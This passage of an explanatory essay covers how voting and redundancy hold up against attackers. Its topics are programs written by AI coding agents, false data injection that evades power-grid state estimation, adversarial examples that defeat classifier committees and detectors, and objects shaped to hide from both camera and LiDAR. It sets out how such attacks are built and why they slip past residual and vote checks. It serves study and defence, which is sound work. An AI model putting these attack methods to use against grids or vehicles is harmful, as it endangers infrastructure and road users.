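In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 language models, and asked for each program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Most of the rejected attempts had produced no usable program.

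The agents did better than the students had, and 27 of the agents' 48 programs got all one million inputs right. Two or more of the other 21 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

That is less than the tenfold excess of 1986, but counting inputs this way understates the problem, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or sixteen. The paper's figures for pairs of programs with identical failures imply that sixteen programs, spanning all three languages, failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Among the Rust programs alone, about 5 joint failures were expected and 419 occurred.

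All sixteen had the same fault. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is very large, even though a small one would contain them. Ron and colleagues also found a rarer fault that resembles the cosine mistake of 1986. Programs written with one of Google's Gemini models measured an angle from the other side, which would have made no difference in exact arithmetic but did with the limited-precision comparison.

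Ron and colleagues then had the programs vote in groups of three, trying all 17,296 possible groups. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, whereas the worst single program failed on 10,469.

Most of the improvement came from outvoting that one bad program. It contributes 218 failures to the average of 387, and the other 47 programs average only 173. Voting is good at removing a fault that only one program has, but it helped much less with the circle fault, which a third of the programs shared. In about a quarter of random groups of three from the 48, at least two programs have that fault, so the vote is wrong on all 419 inputs. This is why voting left a third of the failures in place here, but only about a twentieth in 1986,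 when mistakes were more evenly scattered.

All 11 of Codex's admitted programs were free of failures, so a developer who used only Codex would not have needed a vote. But Ron and colleagues could only discover this by comparing a million results with a trusted reference program, and a developer who already has such a program does not need another version. Voting reduces the risk of relying on a faulty program when developers can't tell which one is good.

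### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

The anti-missile program is a single task, and each combination of agent, model and language attempted it once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader study of 224 programming-contest problems, 12 language models and five programming languages. Most of the models were smaller or older than the strongest available.

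They counted a program, or a vote, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. They then calculated how much more reliable a vote would be than a single program if the programs failed independently, and measured what share of that improvement the vote achieved. For example, if single programs score 0.80 and a vote would score 0.90 if failures were independent, a vote that scores 0.84 achieves 0.4 of the possible improvement.

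| Programs in the vote | Share of the gain, all combinations | All from one model | From different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Reliability rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The share of the gain hardly changed between three programs and five, much as the effective number of independent voters levels off as more are added if their errors are correlated.

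The choice of models mattered most. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain when three programs voted and 69% when five did. Using different programming languages helped a little, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. Littlewood and Miller's idea of using different methods therefore seems to require more than changing the language or prompt.

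The best combination of two models reached a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Combining a strong program with weaker ones that fail on many of the same inputs adds little reliability.

Some of the variety was also superficial. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs. One problem required checking whether certain values on a grid were connected. The 34 programs for it showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most failed because they used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the positions of those values.

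These shares depend on how the researchers defined independence. Their baseline assumes that all of a problem's tests are equally hard, a condition that Eckhardt and Lee showed to be necessary for independence but unlikely to hold. A share of 0.43 therefore measures how far voting falls short of the textbook formula, and doesn't imply that organising the programmers better would recover the rest.

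### When the inputs are not random

In these experiments, voting usually reduced failures even though the programs did not fail independently. None of the experiments used inputs chosen to defeat the vote. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, following a pattern of use that Boeing engineers considered realistic, and Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly at random.

Three points that trigger the circle fault came up in about 0.04% of the agents' tests, but someone who knows about the fault can supply them every time. An attacker might not need access to the programs to find a fault like this. They could give the same specification to the same agents, collect a few dozen programs and look for inputs on which many of them fail.

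Edge cases, meaning inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size, are an obvious place to look for shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues analysed them separately and found that 72% of pairs of programs failed together on them significantly more often than chance would explain, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs.

Random testing found no input that caused as many as half of the 27 programs written by students, or half of the 48 written by AI agents, to fail. But an attacker trying to defeat a majority vote among three programs needs to make only two of them fail, and can search deliberately for an input that does so.

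## False measurements in the electric power grid

The sensor failures on flight 72 and D-AXLA were accidents. Electricity grids use a more elaborate form of the same cross-check, and researchers have studied how it performs when an attacker chooses the false readings.

### Fitting the grid's state to its meters

Meters at substations measure voltages, the power flowing along lines and the power entering or leaving the grid. All these quantities depend on the grid's state, which is the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus (a point where lines, generators or consumers connect). The phase angle is how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. Operators take more measurements than there are unknowns in the state. Because every meter is slightly inaccurate, no state fits all the readings exactly, so software in the control centre looks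 for the one that fits best, a process called state estimation.

Engineers often use a simplified version, the DC model, in which only the phase angles are unknown and the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The readings then follow

z = Hx + e,

where z lists the m readings, x the n unknown angles and e the measurement errors. The matrix H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The software picks the estimate x̂ that makes the squared differences between z and Hx̂ as small as possible in total, with more weight on more accurate meters. What remains, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the software raises an alarm. When meter errors are random and normally distributed, the squared residual, scaled by the meters' accuracy, follows a known distribution that depends only on m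 − n, the number of surplus measurements. Engineers can therefore set τ for whatever rate of false alarms they accept. After an alarm, a common procedure is to drop the reading that fits worst and estimate again.

This works like a vote, although the meters can all measure different things. Each reading has to agree with what the others imply.

### Three meters and two unknowns

Suppose identical lines connect three buses, and bus 3 is the reference. In suitable units, the meter on the line from bus 1 to bus 3 reads x₁, the meter on the line from bus 2 to bus 3 reads x₂, and the meter on the line from bus 1 to bus 2 reads x₁ − x₂. The true values are x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 4, and the meters are perfect and equally weighted.

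| Tampering | Readings | Estimate of x₁ and x₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 4, 6 | 10, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Meter 1 raised by 3 | 13, 4, 6 | 12, 5 | 1, −1, −1 |
| Meters 1 and 3 raised by 3 | 13, 4, 9 | 13, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

Changing only meter 1 leaves a residual, so the software can detect that something is wrong. It can't tell which meter is wrong, because a single false reading on any of the three would explain the mismatch. When meters 1 and 3 change together, the readings are exactly what accurate meters would show if x₁ were 13, so the software can't detect the change.

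Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that this is possible for any H, a result they first published in 2009. The estimate is a fixed linear function of the readings, x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW and W holds the weights. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix. Now let an attacker pick any vector c and add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

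K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual has not changed. If the original readings passed the test, the altered ones pass too, however large c is. In the example, c = (3, 0) and Hc = (3, 0, 3).

Power engineers already had methods for finding several related errors at once, but those methods start with the same residual test, so they also miss these errors. An attacker can also go slightly beyond a = Hc and hide some extra error in the margin that the threshold allows for ordinary noise.

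### What the attacker needs

The attacker must know H and control the right meters, or the computers and communication links that carry their readings. Liu and colleagues consider both difficult. H changes whenever a line goes out of service, and usually only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations.

Liu and colleagues tried five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, and in each of them an attacker could produce some hidden error by changing only four meters, even though the largest grid has 1,122. Four can be enough because a voltage angle affects only the meters near it. If a bus has a single line, its angle affects four readings: the flow at each end of that line and the power entering the grid at each of the two buses it connects. To set one chosen angle in the largest grid to a chosen value, an attacker had to change at most 27 meters.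 An attacker who got control of meters at random would need roughly 30% to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tried the attack on state-of-the-art control-centre software connected to a simulated network of 14 substations. They targeted the reading for a line that nominally carries 260 megawatts (MW). When they changed only that reading, the software detected and removed it once the error exceeded about 30 MW. When they changed seven readings from five substations together, they could shift the target reading by 150 MW without triggering a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW the software could not produce an estimate. They had calculated the false values from the simplified DC model, while the software used the full nonlinear equations, so an approximate model of the grid was enough to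 cause a large error.

The operators would still have seen an unusual number of warnings from another program in the control centre, which works out what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. Its warnings rose from 2 to 27 as the error grew to 150 MW. But those warnings are about the apparent state of the grid, so they might lead operators to try to correct a problem that doesn't exist.

### Protecting some of the meters

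An operator can block these attacks without securing every meter. Hidden false data must have the form Hc, and the attacker cannot change the reading of a protected meter, so Hc must be zero there. If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, only c = 0 meets this condition, and no attack is possible. Otherwise, some nonzero c also meets it, and an attack remains possible. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* finds that protecting a basic set of measurements, one that determines the whole state, is necessary and sufficient. In the three-meter example, the operator must protect at least two meters, and any two are enough.

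Ruling out every hidden attack takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2018) works through a 14-bus grid with 17 meters and 13 unknown angles, so the operator must protect 13 meters. The smallest hidden attacks on this grid use two meters, and protecting three well-chosen meters stops all of those. An operator who thinks that attackers can reach only a few meters can therefore protect far fewer.

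Extra unprotected meters help less. In the network that Teixeira and colleagues used, taking every possible measurement increased the number of readings an attacker had to change, but did not make any vulnerable reading completely safe.

### Correcting false readings

Operators would like to recover the grid's true state as well as detect tampering. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that, in a linear system without measurement noise, the state can be recovered despite any s falsified sensors if and only if the remaining sensors still determine it no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

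To see why the number is 2s, suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves the state undetermined. Then two different states, A and B, give identical readings on all the other sensors. Now suppose half of the 2s sensors show the readings for A and the other half show those for B. Either the state is A and the second half is false, or the state is B and the first half is false. Both explanations involve s false sensors, so the readings don't determine which is true. Conversely, if two different states can each explain the same readings with at most s false sensors, both states must give the same readings on every sensor outside those two groups. Removing the two groups, which contain at most 2s sensors in total, therefore leaves the state undetermined.

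Detection requires only that the state stay determined after any s sensors are removed, half as many as for correction. Any s false sensors will then leave some inconsistency in the readings. The three-meter example meets this condition for s = 1, but it fails the condition for correction because removing two meters leaves only one, which can't determine two unknowns.

A fourth meter that measures the total power arriving at bus 3, x₁ + x₂, makes it possible to correct a single false reading. If meter 1 is raised by 3, the readings are 13, 4, 6 and 14, and an error in meter 1 is the only explanation that involves only one false meter. A second copy of meter 1 would not allow this correction, because removing meters 2 and 3 would leave x₂ unknown. But if the attacker raises meters 1 and 3 together, the readings become 13, 4, 9 and 14. The first three agree, so software looking for the fewest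 false meters rejects the fourth, which is correct, just as the working sensor on D-AXLA was rejected.

If every sensor measures the whole state, the condition reduces to needing 2s + 1 channels to outvote s bad ones. Most grid meters measure only a small part of the state, so a grid can have many more meters than it needs overall and still have too few in one place. Four meters were enough for a hidden attack on the 1,122-meter grid, which means that removing those four leaves the state undetermined. A method that uses only one set of readings therefore can't guarantee that it will correct two false meters in that grid, or even one in the 14-bus grid, where two meters were enough for a hidden attack.

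Readings taken over time can help correct false ones if the system changes in a known way. Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all linear systems, a long enough series of readings can be corrected when fewer than half the sensors are false, provided the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Identifying the false sensors exactly can take too much computation to be practical, so they also propose a faster method that works under stricter conditions.

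### The full alternating-current model

The DC model ignores voltage magnitudes and becomes less accurate in large grids, which raised doubts about whether the result matters in practice. In the full alternating-current model, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function. The error-free readings that physics allows form a curved surface in the space of possible readings, and the residual measures how far the actual readings are from that surface. False data that shifts the readings along the surface passes the test, just as adding Hc does in the linear case.

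Researchers had known for years that an attacker who knows h can do this. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that an attacker can use past measurements instead of detailed knowledge of the grid. They trained a neural network on up to 1,440 sets of simulated readings from each of six test grids of 14 to 200 buses. The network's design included the general form of the power equations, which is the same for every grid, but not the properties of the particular lines.

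When the threshold was set to flag 5% of genuine readings, about 95% of the false ones passed, so the test could hardly tell them apart. Tripling the size of the change lowered that share to 92.4%. A detector trained to recognize normal readings did no better, and missed 96.9% of the standard attacks. Xiao and Weng prove that the size of the change should not matter if the neural network reproduces genuine readings perfectly, which a real one does not. Their main tests also let the attacker alter every reading. On the 14-bus grid, attacks succeeded far less often once the attacker controlled too few meters, and less often when the attacker had less past data.

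### From a wrong estimate to an overloaded line

A false estimate causes physical damage only if it leads the operator to do something harmful. It usually does this by making demand appear to have moved from one place to another. The control software then adjusts the generators to match the false demand, and the actual power flows may overload a line.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* that using false data to overload a line is very hard on a well-run grid. Operators normally follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits if any one line or generator fails. This leaves spare capacity that an attacker has to use up first. In tests on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses, even an attacker with complete knowledge of the control software could not overload a line in normal operation. Chu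 and colleagues then targeted 25 lines that would approach or exceed their limits after a failure elsewhere. The attacks could overload eight of them, mostly by less than 10%, but only if a specific other line or transformer actually failed. An attacker able to cause that failure could probably shut down several lines directly and would not need false data.

One of these attacks required control of measurements across almost half the grid. Four meters were enough in the earlier experiments, but those attacks only had to cause an error somewhere, which is much easier than overloading a chosen line while keeping the apparent changes in demand small. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) reports similar results from a simulation of a complete control system.

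The attacks did hide a loss of safety margin. In one case, the operator's screen would have shown that the grid could withstand any single failure, when one such failure would have loaded a line to 112% of its limit. Some attackers may seek profit rather than damage to equipment. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) considers traders who bet on the difference between day-ahead and real-time electricity prices. The real-time price depends on the estimated state, so a trader who can shift the estimate can profit while every line stays within its limits. In the paper's simulation of a 30-bus grid, the operator could remove the effect of the traders' best attacks by defending a very small set of measurements.

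### Checks that use other information

If false readings fit the physics perfectly, the operator needs information that did not come from the same meters. Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, can provide an independent measurement of part of the state, although an attacker who also controls those units can make their readings agree with the rest. The operator can also use knowledge of which states are likely. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal to compare the estimate with a previously calculated probability distribution of the grid's state.

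Chu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes in demand, since a hidden attack on line flows has to make consumers appear to use power in the wrong places. An attacker who knows about this check can keep each apparent change small, as the simulated attacker did by limiting it to 10% or 20% of the demand at each bus. But spreading the same effect over smaller changes means falsifying the readings at more buses, so the check can make an attack harder even when it never raises an alarm.

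## Image classifiers, cameras and LiDAR

Grid software can check meter readings against the laws of electricity. No known equation holds for every genuine photograph of a stop sign, so a machine vision system needs another way to cross-check its input. Its designers can run several models on the same image and compare the outputs. They can also observe the same scene with sensors that work in different ways, usually a camera and a LiDAR.

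An attacker can defeat several models with one picture that enough of them misread, but defeating several sensors generally requires changing something in the street or interfering with more than one instrument.

### One altered picture and several models

An attacker who has a copy of a classifier can make an adversarial example by calculating whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make a wrong answer more likely. Such examples often transfer to other classifiers, much as attack texts can transfer between language models. Networks that learned the same task from similar pictures rely on many of the same patterns, including faint ones that people don't notice, so a change that disturbs a shared pattern affects every network that relies on it.

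We can roughly estimate what an attacker gains from this if we simplify by supposing that each model scores a picture by a weighted sum of its pixels. We can call the list of weights the model's direction. The smallest change that fools a model runs along its direction, and the effect of that change on a second model is proportional to c, the cosine of the angle between the two models' directions. The change transfers completely if c = 1 and has no effect on the second model if c = 0.

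An attacker who knows all the models doesn't have to hope for transfer, because they can look for one change that fools every model. If N models are equally hard to fool and every pair has the same c, the smallest such change is

√(N / (1 + (N − 1)c))

times as large as the change that fools one model. The expression under the root is the effective number of independent voters, with c in place of the correlation ρ. Three models with c = 0 make the necessary change 1.7 times as large, and nine make it 3 times as large. If c is 0.3, the factor stays below 1.83 however many models there are. A majority vote is cheaper to defeat, because fooling two of three unrelated models takes a change only 1.4 times as large.

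Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, so these figures are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that a committee can be fairly easy to fool even if no attack on one member transfers to another. In this calculation, an attack on the committee is impossible only if every change that pushes some models towards the wrong answer pushes others away from it. Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance between programs is a similar idea.

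The voter usually adds little protection. If it averages the models' scores, the average is just another calculation, so an attacker can treat the models and the voter as one large network.

### Weak defences in combination

By 2017, researchers had broken many individual defences against adversarial examples. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences would be strong together. They tried three combinations, always assuming that the attacker knew the whole system:

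- In "feature squeezing", one classifier reads the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. The system raises an alarm if the answers differ too much, on the theory that the coarser copies lose the attacker's small changes.
- In an "ensemble of specialists", one network recognises all ten digits and 20 others recognise only some of them. A picture looks suspicious if the networks that know a digit do not all agree on it.
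- The last combination joined three detectors that different researchers had developed separately. It rejected a picture if any of them raised an alarm.

He and colleagues defeated all three by optimising one picture against the whole combination. Against the first two, they succeeded with every picture they tried. They measured the size of each change as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

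| Combination | Pictures | Change needed with no defence | Change needed against the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations made the attacker change the pictures more. But a change of 0.18, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The MNIST result for feature squeezing is weaker evidence. He and colleagues call a change of 4.76 very small, but spread evenly, it would shift every pixel by 17% of the full range, which a person would probably notice.

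With the specialists, the attacker had to fool the 11 networks that could output the digit the attacker wanted. This took a change 81% larger than fooling one network did, about what three unrelated models would require in the simplified calculation.

Most of feature squeezing's strength came from reducing the colours. On MNIST, that step alone forced an attacker to make a change of 3.86, so the rest of the system added less than a quarter. On CIFAR-10, the attack on colour reduction alone needed a change of 0.95, more than the attack on the whole system. That attack must have missed smaller changes, because a picture that passes the whole check almost always fools the colour-reduced classifier too. Such figures are upper limits on the change an attacker needs, and a better search may lower them.

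The three copies also disagreed less on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures than on genuine ones, with average disagreement scores of 0.168 and 0.225 respectively. The attacker had made the copies agree, much as coordinated false data can make measurements on a power grid agree.

For the three separate detectors, He and colleagues measured how often a picture they had optimised to pass one also passed another. Detector A is a network trained to tell altered pictures from originals. Detector B is trained to do the same from the classifier's internal values. Detector C checks whether the values in the classifier's last hidden layer look typical.

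| Optimised to pass | Also passes A | Also passes B | Also passes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Detector B | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Detector C | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Adding C to A or B therefore gives almost no extra protection against an attacker who can already evade that detector. A or B catches most pictures that an attacker optimised against C alone, but few attackers who know about both detectors would target only C.

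### Later committees

Researchers have continued to build committees of image classifiers, often with good results. The significance of those results depends on whether the attack targeted one classifier or the whole committee.

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) trained up to 72 classifiers, each on pictures transformed in a different way, for example by rotating, compressing or cleaning them. Most of their tests used pictures altered to fool a single unprotected network, and the classifiers did well against these when combined as a committee. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, a randomly chosen classifier got 52% of the altered pictures wrong, while the committee's averaged output was wrong on 35%.

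They also considered an attacker who cannot see inside the system but can train an imitation of it on its answers. Pictures with medium-sized changes that fooled the imitation of an unprotected network also fooled the original 72% of the time. For a committee of 12, diversity reduced the rate to 60%, so most of these attacks still worked.

One of their two attacks on the entire committee was greedy, meaning that it fooled one member after another until it had enough votes or had changed the picture too much. Against 22 members, it succeeded 7.4% of the time when the change could be at most 5% of the picture's size, measured in the same way. With a limit of 27.5%, it succeeded 71.8% of the time and fooled 18 members on average. Each of these pictures took 34 seconds to make, 170 times as long as one that fools the unprotected network.

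Meng and colleagues argue that people or a detector would probably notice such heavy distortion, and on MNIST a detector did catch about 90% of the pictures. But the greedy attack was not designed to evade the detector, and He and colleagues had shown that an attacker can include detectors in the optimisation. A wait of 34 seconds would also do little to deter someone who needs only one picture.

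A more recent committee applies N-version programming to traffic signs. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three networks of different designs on the same German traffic signs. Their voter adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each sign. It gives more weight to networks that made fewer dangerous mistakes in earlier tests, such as taking a speed limit of 60 for 120. They tested it against an attack that changes the picture in one step and a stronger one that takes ten smaller steps:

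| Share of signs read correctly | Unaltered | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 93.0% | 46.9% |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 55.5% |
| Weighted vote | 98.4% | 98.2% | 62.2% |

The vote looks almost immune to the one-step attack, but it gets more than a third of the signs wrong under the ten-step attack. Gao and colleagues mainly compare the vote with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, and the gain over AlexNet is about 15 percentage points. The gain over the best single network is only about 5 points.

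The vote was more useful for preventing dangerous mistakes. Under the ten-step attack, it made 48 dangerous mistakes on roughly 6,300 pictures, while the best single network made 118. A plain majority vote made 338, so the choice of voter mattered more here than the number of networks. The plain vote probably made so many because it used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed.

Gao and colleagues do not specify which network the attack targeted, and they report no attack on the vote itself. Their results are evidence that the committee helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it or can't attack all of it, but they provide little information about one who optimises against all three networks and the weights.

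Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, deal with attacks on the models themselves, for example by someone who exploits a flaw in the software that runs them. They imitated the damage by inserting a random wrong value into each of three traffic-sign networks, which lowered their accuracy from between 92% and 96% to between 75% and 77%. The defence, which they call rejuvenation, regularly reloads a model from a safe copy. They then calculated how reliable the system would be if it reloaded one model every five minutes:

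| Models | Reliability without regular reloading | With regular reloading |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two models do better than three because the system gives no answer when the two disagree, and the calculation doesn't count this as an error. As with the Gothenburg signals, withholding an answer helps only if the system can safely go without one.

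These figures are weak evidence of how the system would handle altered pictures. Wen and colleagues did not test an optimised attack on either a single model or the vote, and they assume that the voter cannot fail. Reloading a model removes damage to its memory, but the restored model would still misclassify an altered sign. Even on ordinary pictures, the networks' errors were far from independent. On average, the errors shared by two networks equalled 37% of the worse network's errors.

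### What a reliable detector would imply

Altered pictures can be hard to detect, even though detecting them seems easier than working out what the original showed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten proposed detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. Researchers had thought that altered pictures had certain properties that genuine ones lacked, but the paper showed that attackers could make altered pictures without those properties.

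*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. This is also a reason to doubt that detection is much easier than robust classification.

Suppose a classifier and its detector work perfectly up to size ε. They accept every genuine picture and classify it correctly. If someone changes a genuine picture by at most ε, the detector raises an alarm or the classifier still gives the right answer. Now take a picture that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2:

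1. If the detector accepts the picture, use the classifier's answer, which must be right.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the classifier's answer for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the classifier must label it correctly. If the detector and classifier sometimes make mistakes, the new classifier has a similar error rate.

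Fawzi and colleagues' result about false sensors has the same factor of two. The search is impractical because there are astronomically many pictures within ε/2.

Tramèr therefore uses the result to check published claims. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the claimed performance would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. It is much more likely that the tests were too weak than that 12 groups had found such a classifier without noticing. Converting a detector into a classifier also requires no extra training data. So if the available data are not enough to learn a robust classifier, even one with unlimited running time, they are not enough to learn a detector robust to changes twice as large.

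The proof does not rule out good detectors. A detector might run quickly even though the classifier built from it would never finish its search. A detector could also still catch accidental damage, or attacks by someone who doesn't know the detector is there.

It also applies if the detector can use a second sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with, but its conclusion is then unsurprising, because a classifier that also has reliable data from that sensor may well recognise the object despite the altered picture.

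### An object that both sensors missed

Self-driving cars often combine a camera with a LiDAR, partly so that if an attacker deceives only one of them, the software can in principle rely on the other. For example, a sticker on an object changes its colours but hardly affects the distances that a LiDAR measures.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered an object's shape because shape affects both sensors' data. They had a computer adjust the surface of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until neither the network processing camera images nor the one processing LiDAR data detected it. The networks came from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for self-driving cars. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew both networks completely.

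The study is known for a success rate above 90%, but that figure comes from objects that existed only in software. The physical tests were smaller:

| Test | Physical parts | Result with the altered object | Result with an ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects drawn into 100 recorded street scenes, 7 metres ahead | None of the objects, though the recordings were of real streets | Both networks missed it in 91% to 100% of scenes | Detected in every scene |
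| A 75-centimetre cube on a road | Printed cube, car and LiDAR, but no camera | Missed in 107 of 108 LiDAR frames | Detected in 84 of 99 frames |
| A miniature cone, 6.67 times smaller than the full-size design | Printed cone, camera, LiDAR and model road | Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions | Missed at 1 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | None | Collision in all 100 runs | No collisions in 100 runs |

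Only the miniature test placed a printed object in front of both sensors. It used twenty positions, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 68% to 99%. All the positions were within a six-centimetre square where the ordinary cone was easiest to detect. The cube test used a full-size object, but with an older LiDAR network and no camera. Cao and colleagues never tried the attack on a complete self-driving car, because of the cost and the danger.

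The recorded scenes give better evidence about why the attack works. Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of these scenes, so the optimisation rather than the rough surface made the object hard to detect. The effect also transferred to other networks. Toy cars that the researchers optimised against one pair of networks went undetected by another pair about 75% of the time. A pair with a different LiDAR network missed the printed cone at 17 of 20 positions, although it also missed the ordinary cone at 4 of those positions.

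Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object. In a successful attack, therefore, no rule for combining the two networks' detections could have revealed the object, just as no vote among D-AXLA's three readings could have identified the frozen sensors. But both sensors still received light from the object, which the networks failed to recognise. A cruder check for anything solid in the lane might have caught it, though probably with more false alarms.

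Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which may use radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues doubt that this would be enough protection, because it often fails to prevent a crash and a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind. They lowered the attack's success rate to 66% by smoothing the sensor data and, in a separate test, to 69% by retraining a camera network on altered objects. An attacker who knew about these defences might do better.

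### What the sensors still share

Two sensors on one car detect the same objects, and the same software combines their data. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, that this software is a new point of failure. They reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Only seven covered attacks on systems that combine sensors, and only 15 included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they described.

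Software can combine camera and LiDAR data in two main ways. In late fusion, separate networks interpret the data from each sensor, and the software then compares or merges their results. The versions of Apollo and Autoware that Cao and colleagues attacked used late fusion. In early fusion, the software merges the data first, and one network interprets the combined data. This can use details that neither sensor reveals alone, but it leaves no separate results to compare. Cao and colleagues did not test systems in which a neural network does the merging, so their attack success rates may not apply to those systems.

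An attacker can sometimes defeat a combined system through one sensor. Khan and colleagues describe several such attacks, including one that feeds the LiDAR false data consistent with the camera's image. They also cite a 2024 study in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Radar may make an attack harder, but it also responds to an object's shape, so it isn't fully independent of the other sensors.

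In their own demonstration, Khan and colleagues tried to make a car's software detect a pedestrian who wasn't there by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and adding matching points to the LiDAR data. The software reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

This is weak evidence about combined sensors. The demonstration ran entirely in software, and the published result is a single example with no success rate. The model was PointPillars, which the survey elsewhere lists as a LiDAR-only method. If the version used in the demonstration took no camera input, the pasted picture had no effect and the LiDAR points alone produced the result.

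Doing this on a street would be much harder. The attacker would need equipment within sight of the car and a rough idea of how its sensors are mounted, and would have to fool both sensors within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. Filters in car cameras also block much of the infrared light that Khan and colleagues propose to use.

A specially shaped object avoids the timing problem because it is in view of both sensors. The attacker still has to make the object and place it on the road, and it has to work as the car approaches. In simulated tests at distances of 5 to 35 metres, Cao and colleagues' cone worked more than 95% of the time. By comparison, an attacker who can feed a picture directly to a committee of classifiers needs only a computer. The slowest CIFAR-100 attack that Meng and colleagues report took about half a minute.

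## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

The three traffic-sign networks that Gao and colleagues combined were all trained on the same images, so someone who poisoned those images could have damaged all three at once. Two pressure sensors on one tap have the same weakness, because a blockage affects both. Just as engineers can give each sensor its own tap, a developer can train each model on its own separate part of the data, so that one poisoned example reaches only one model.

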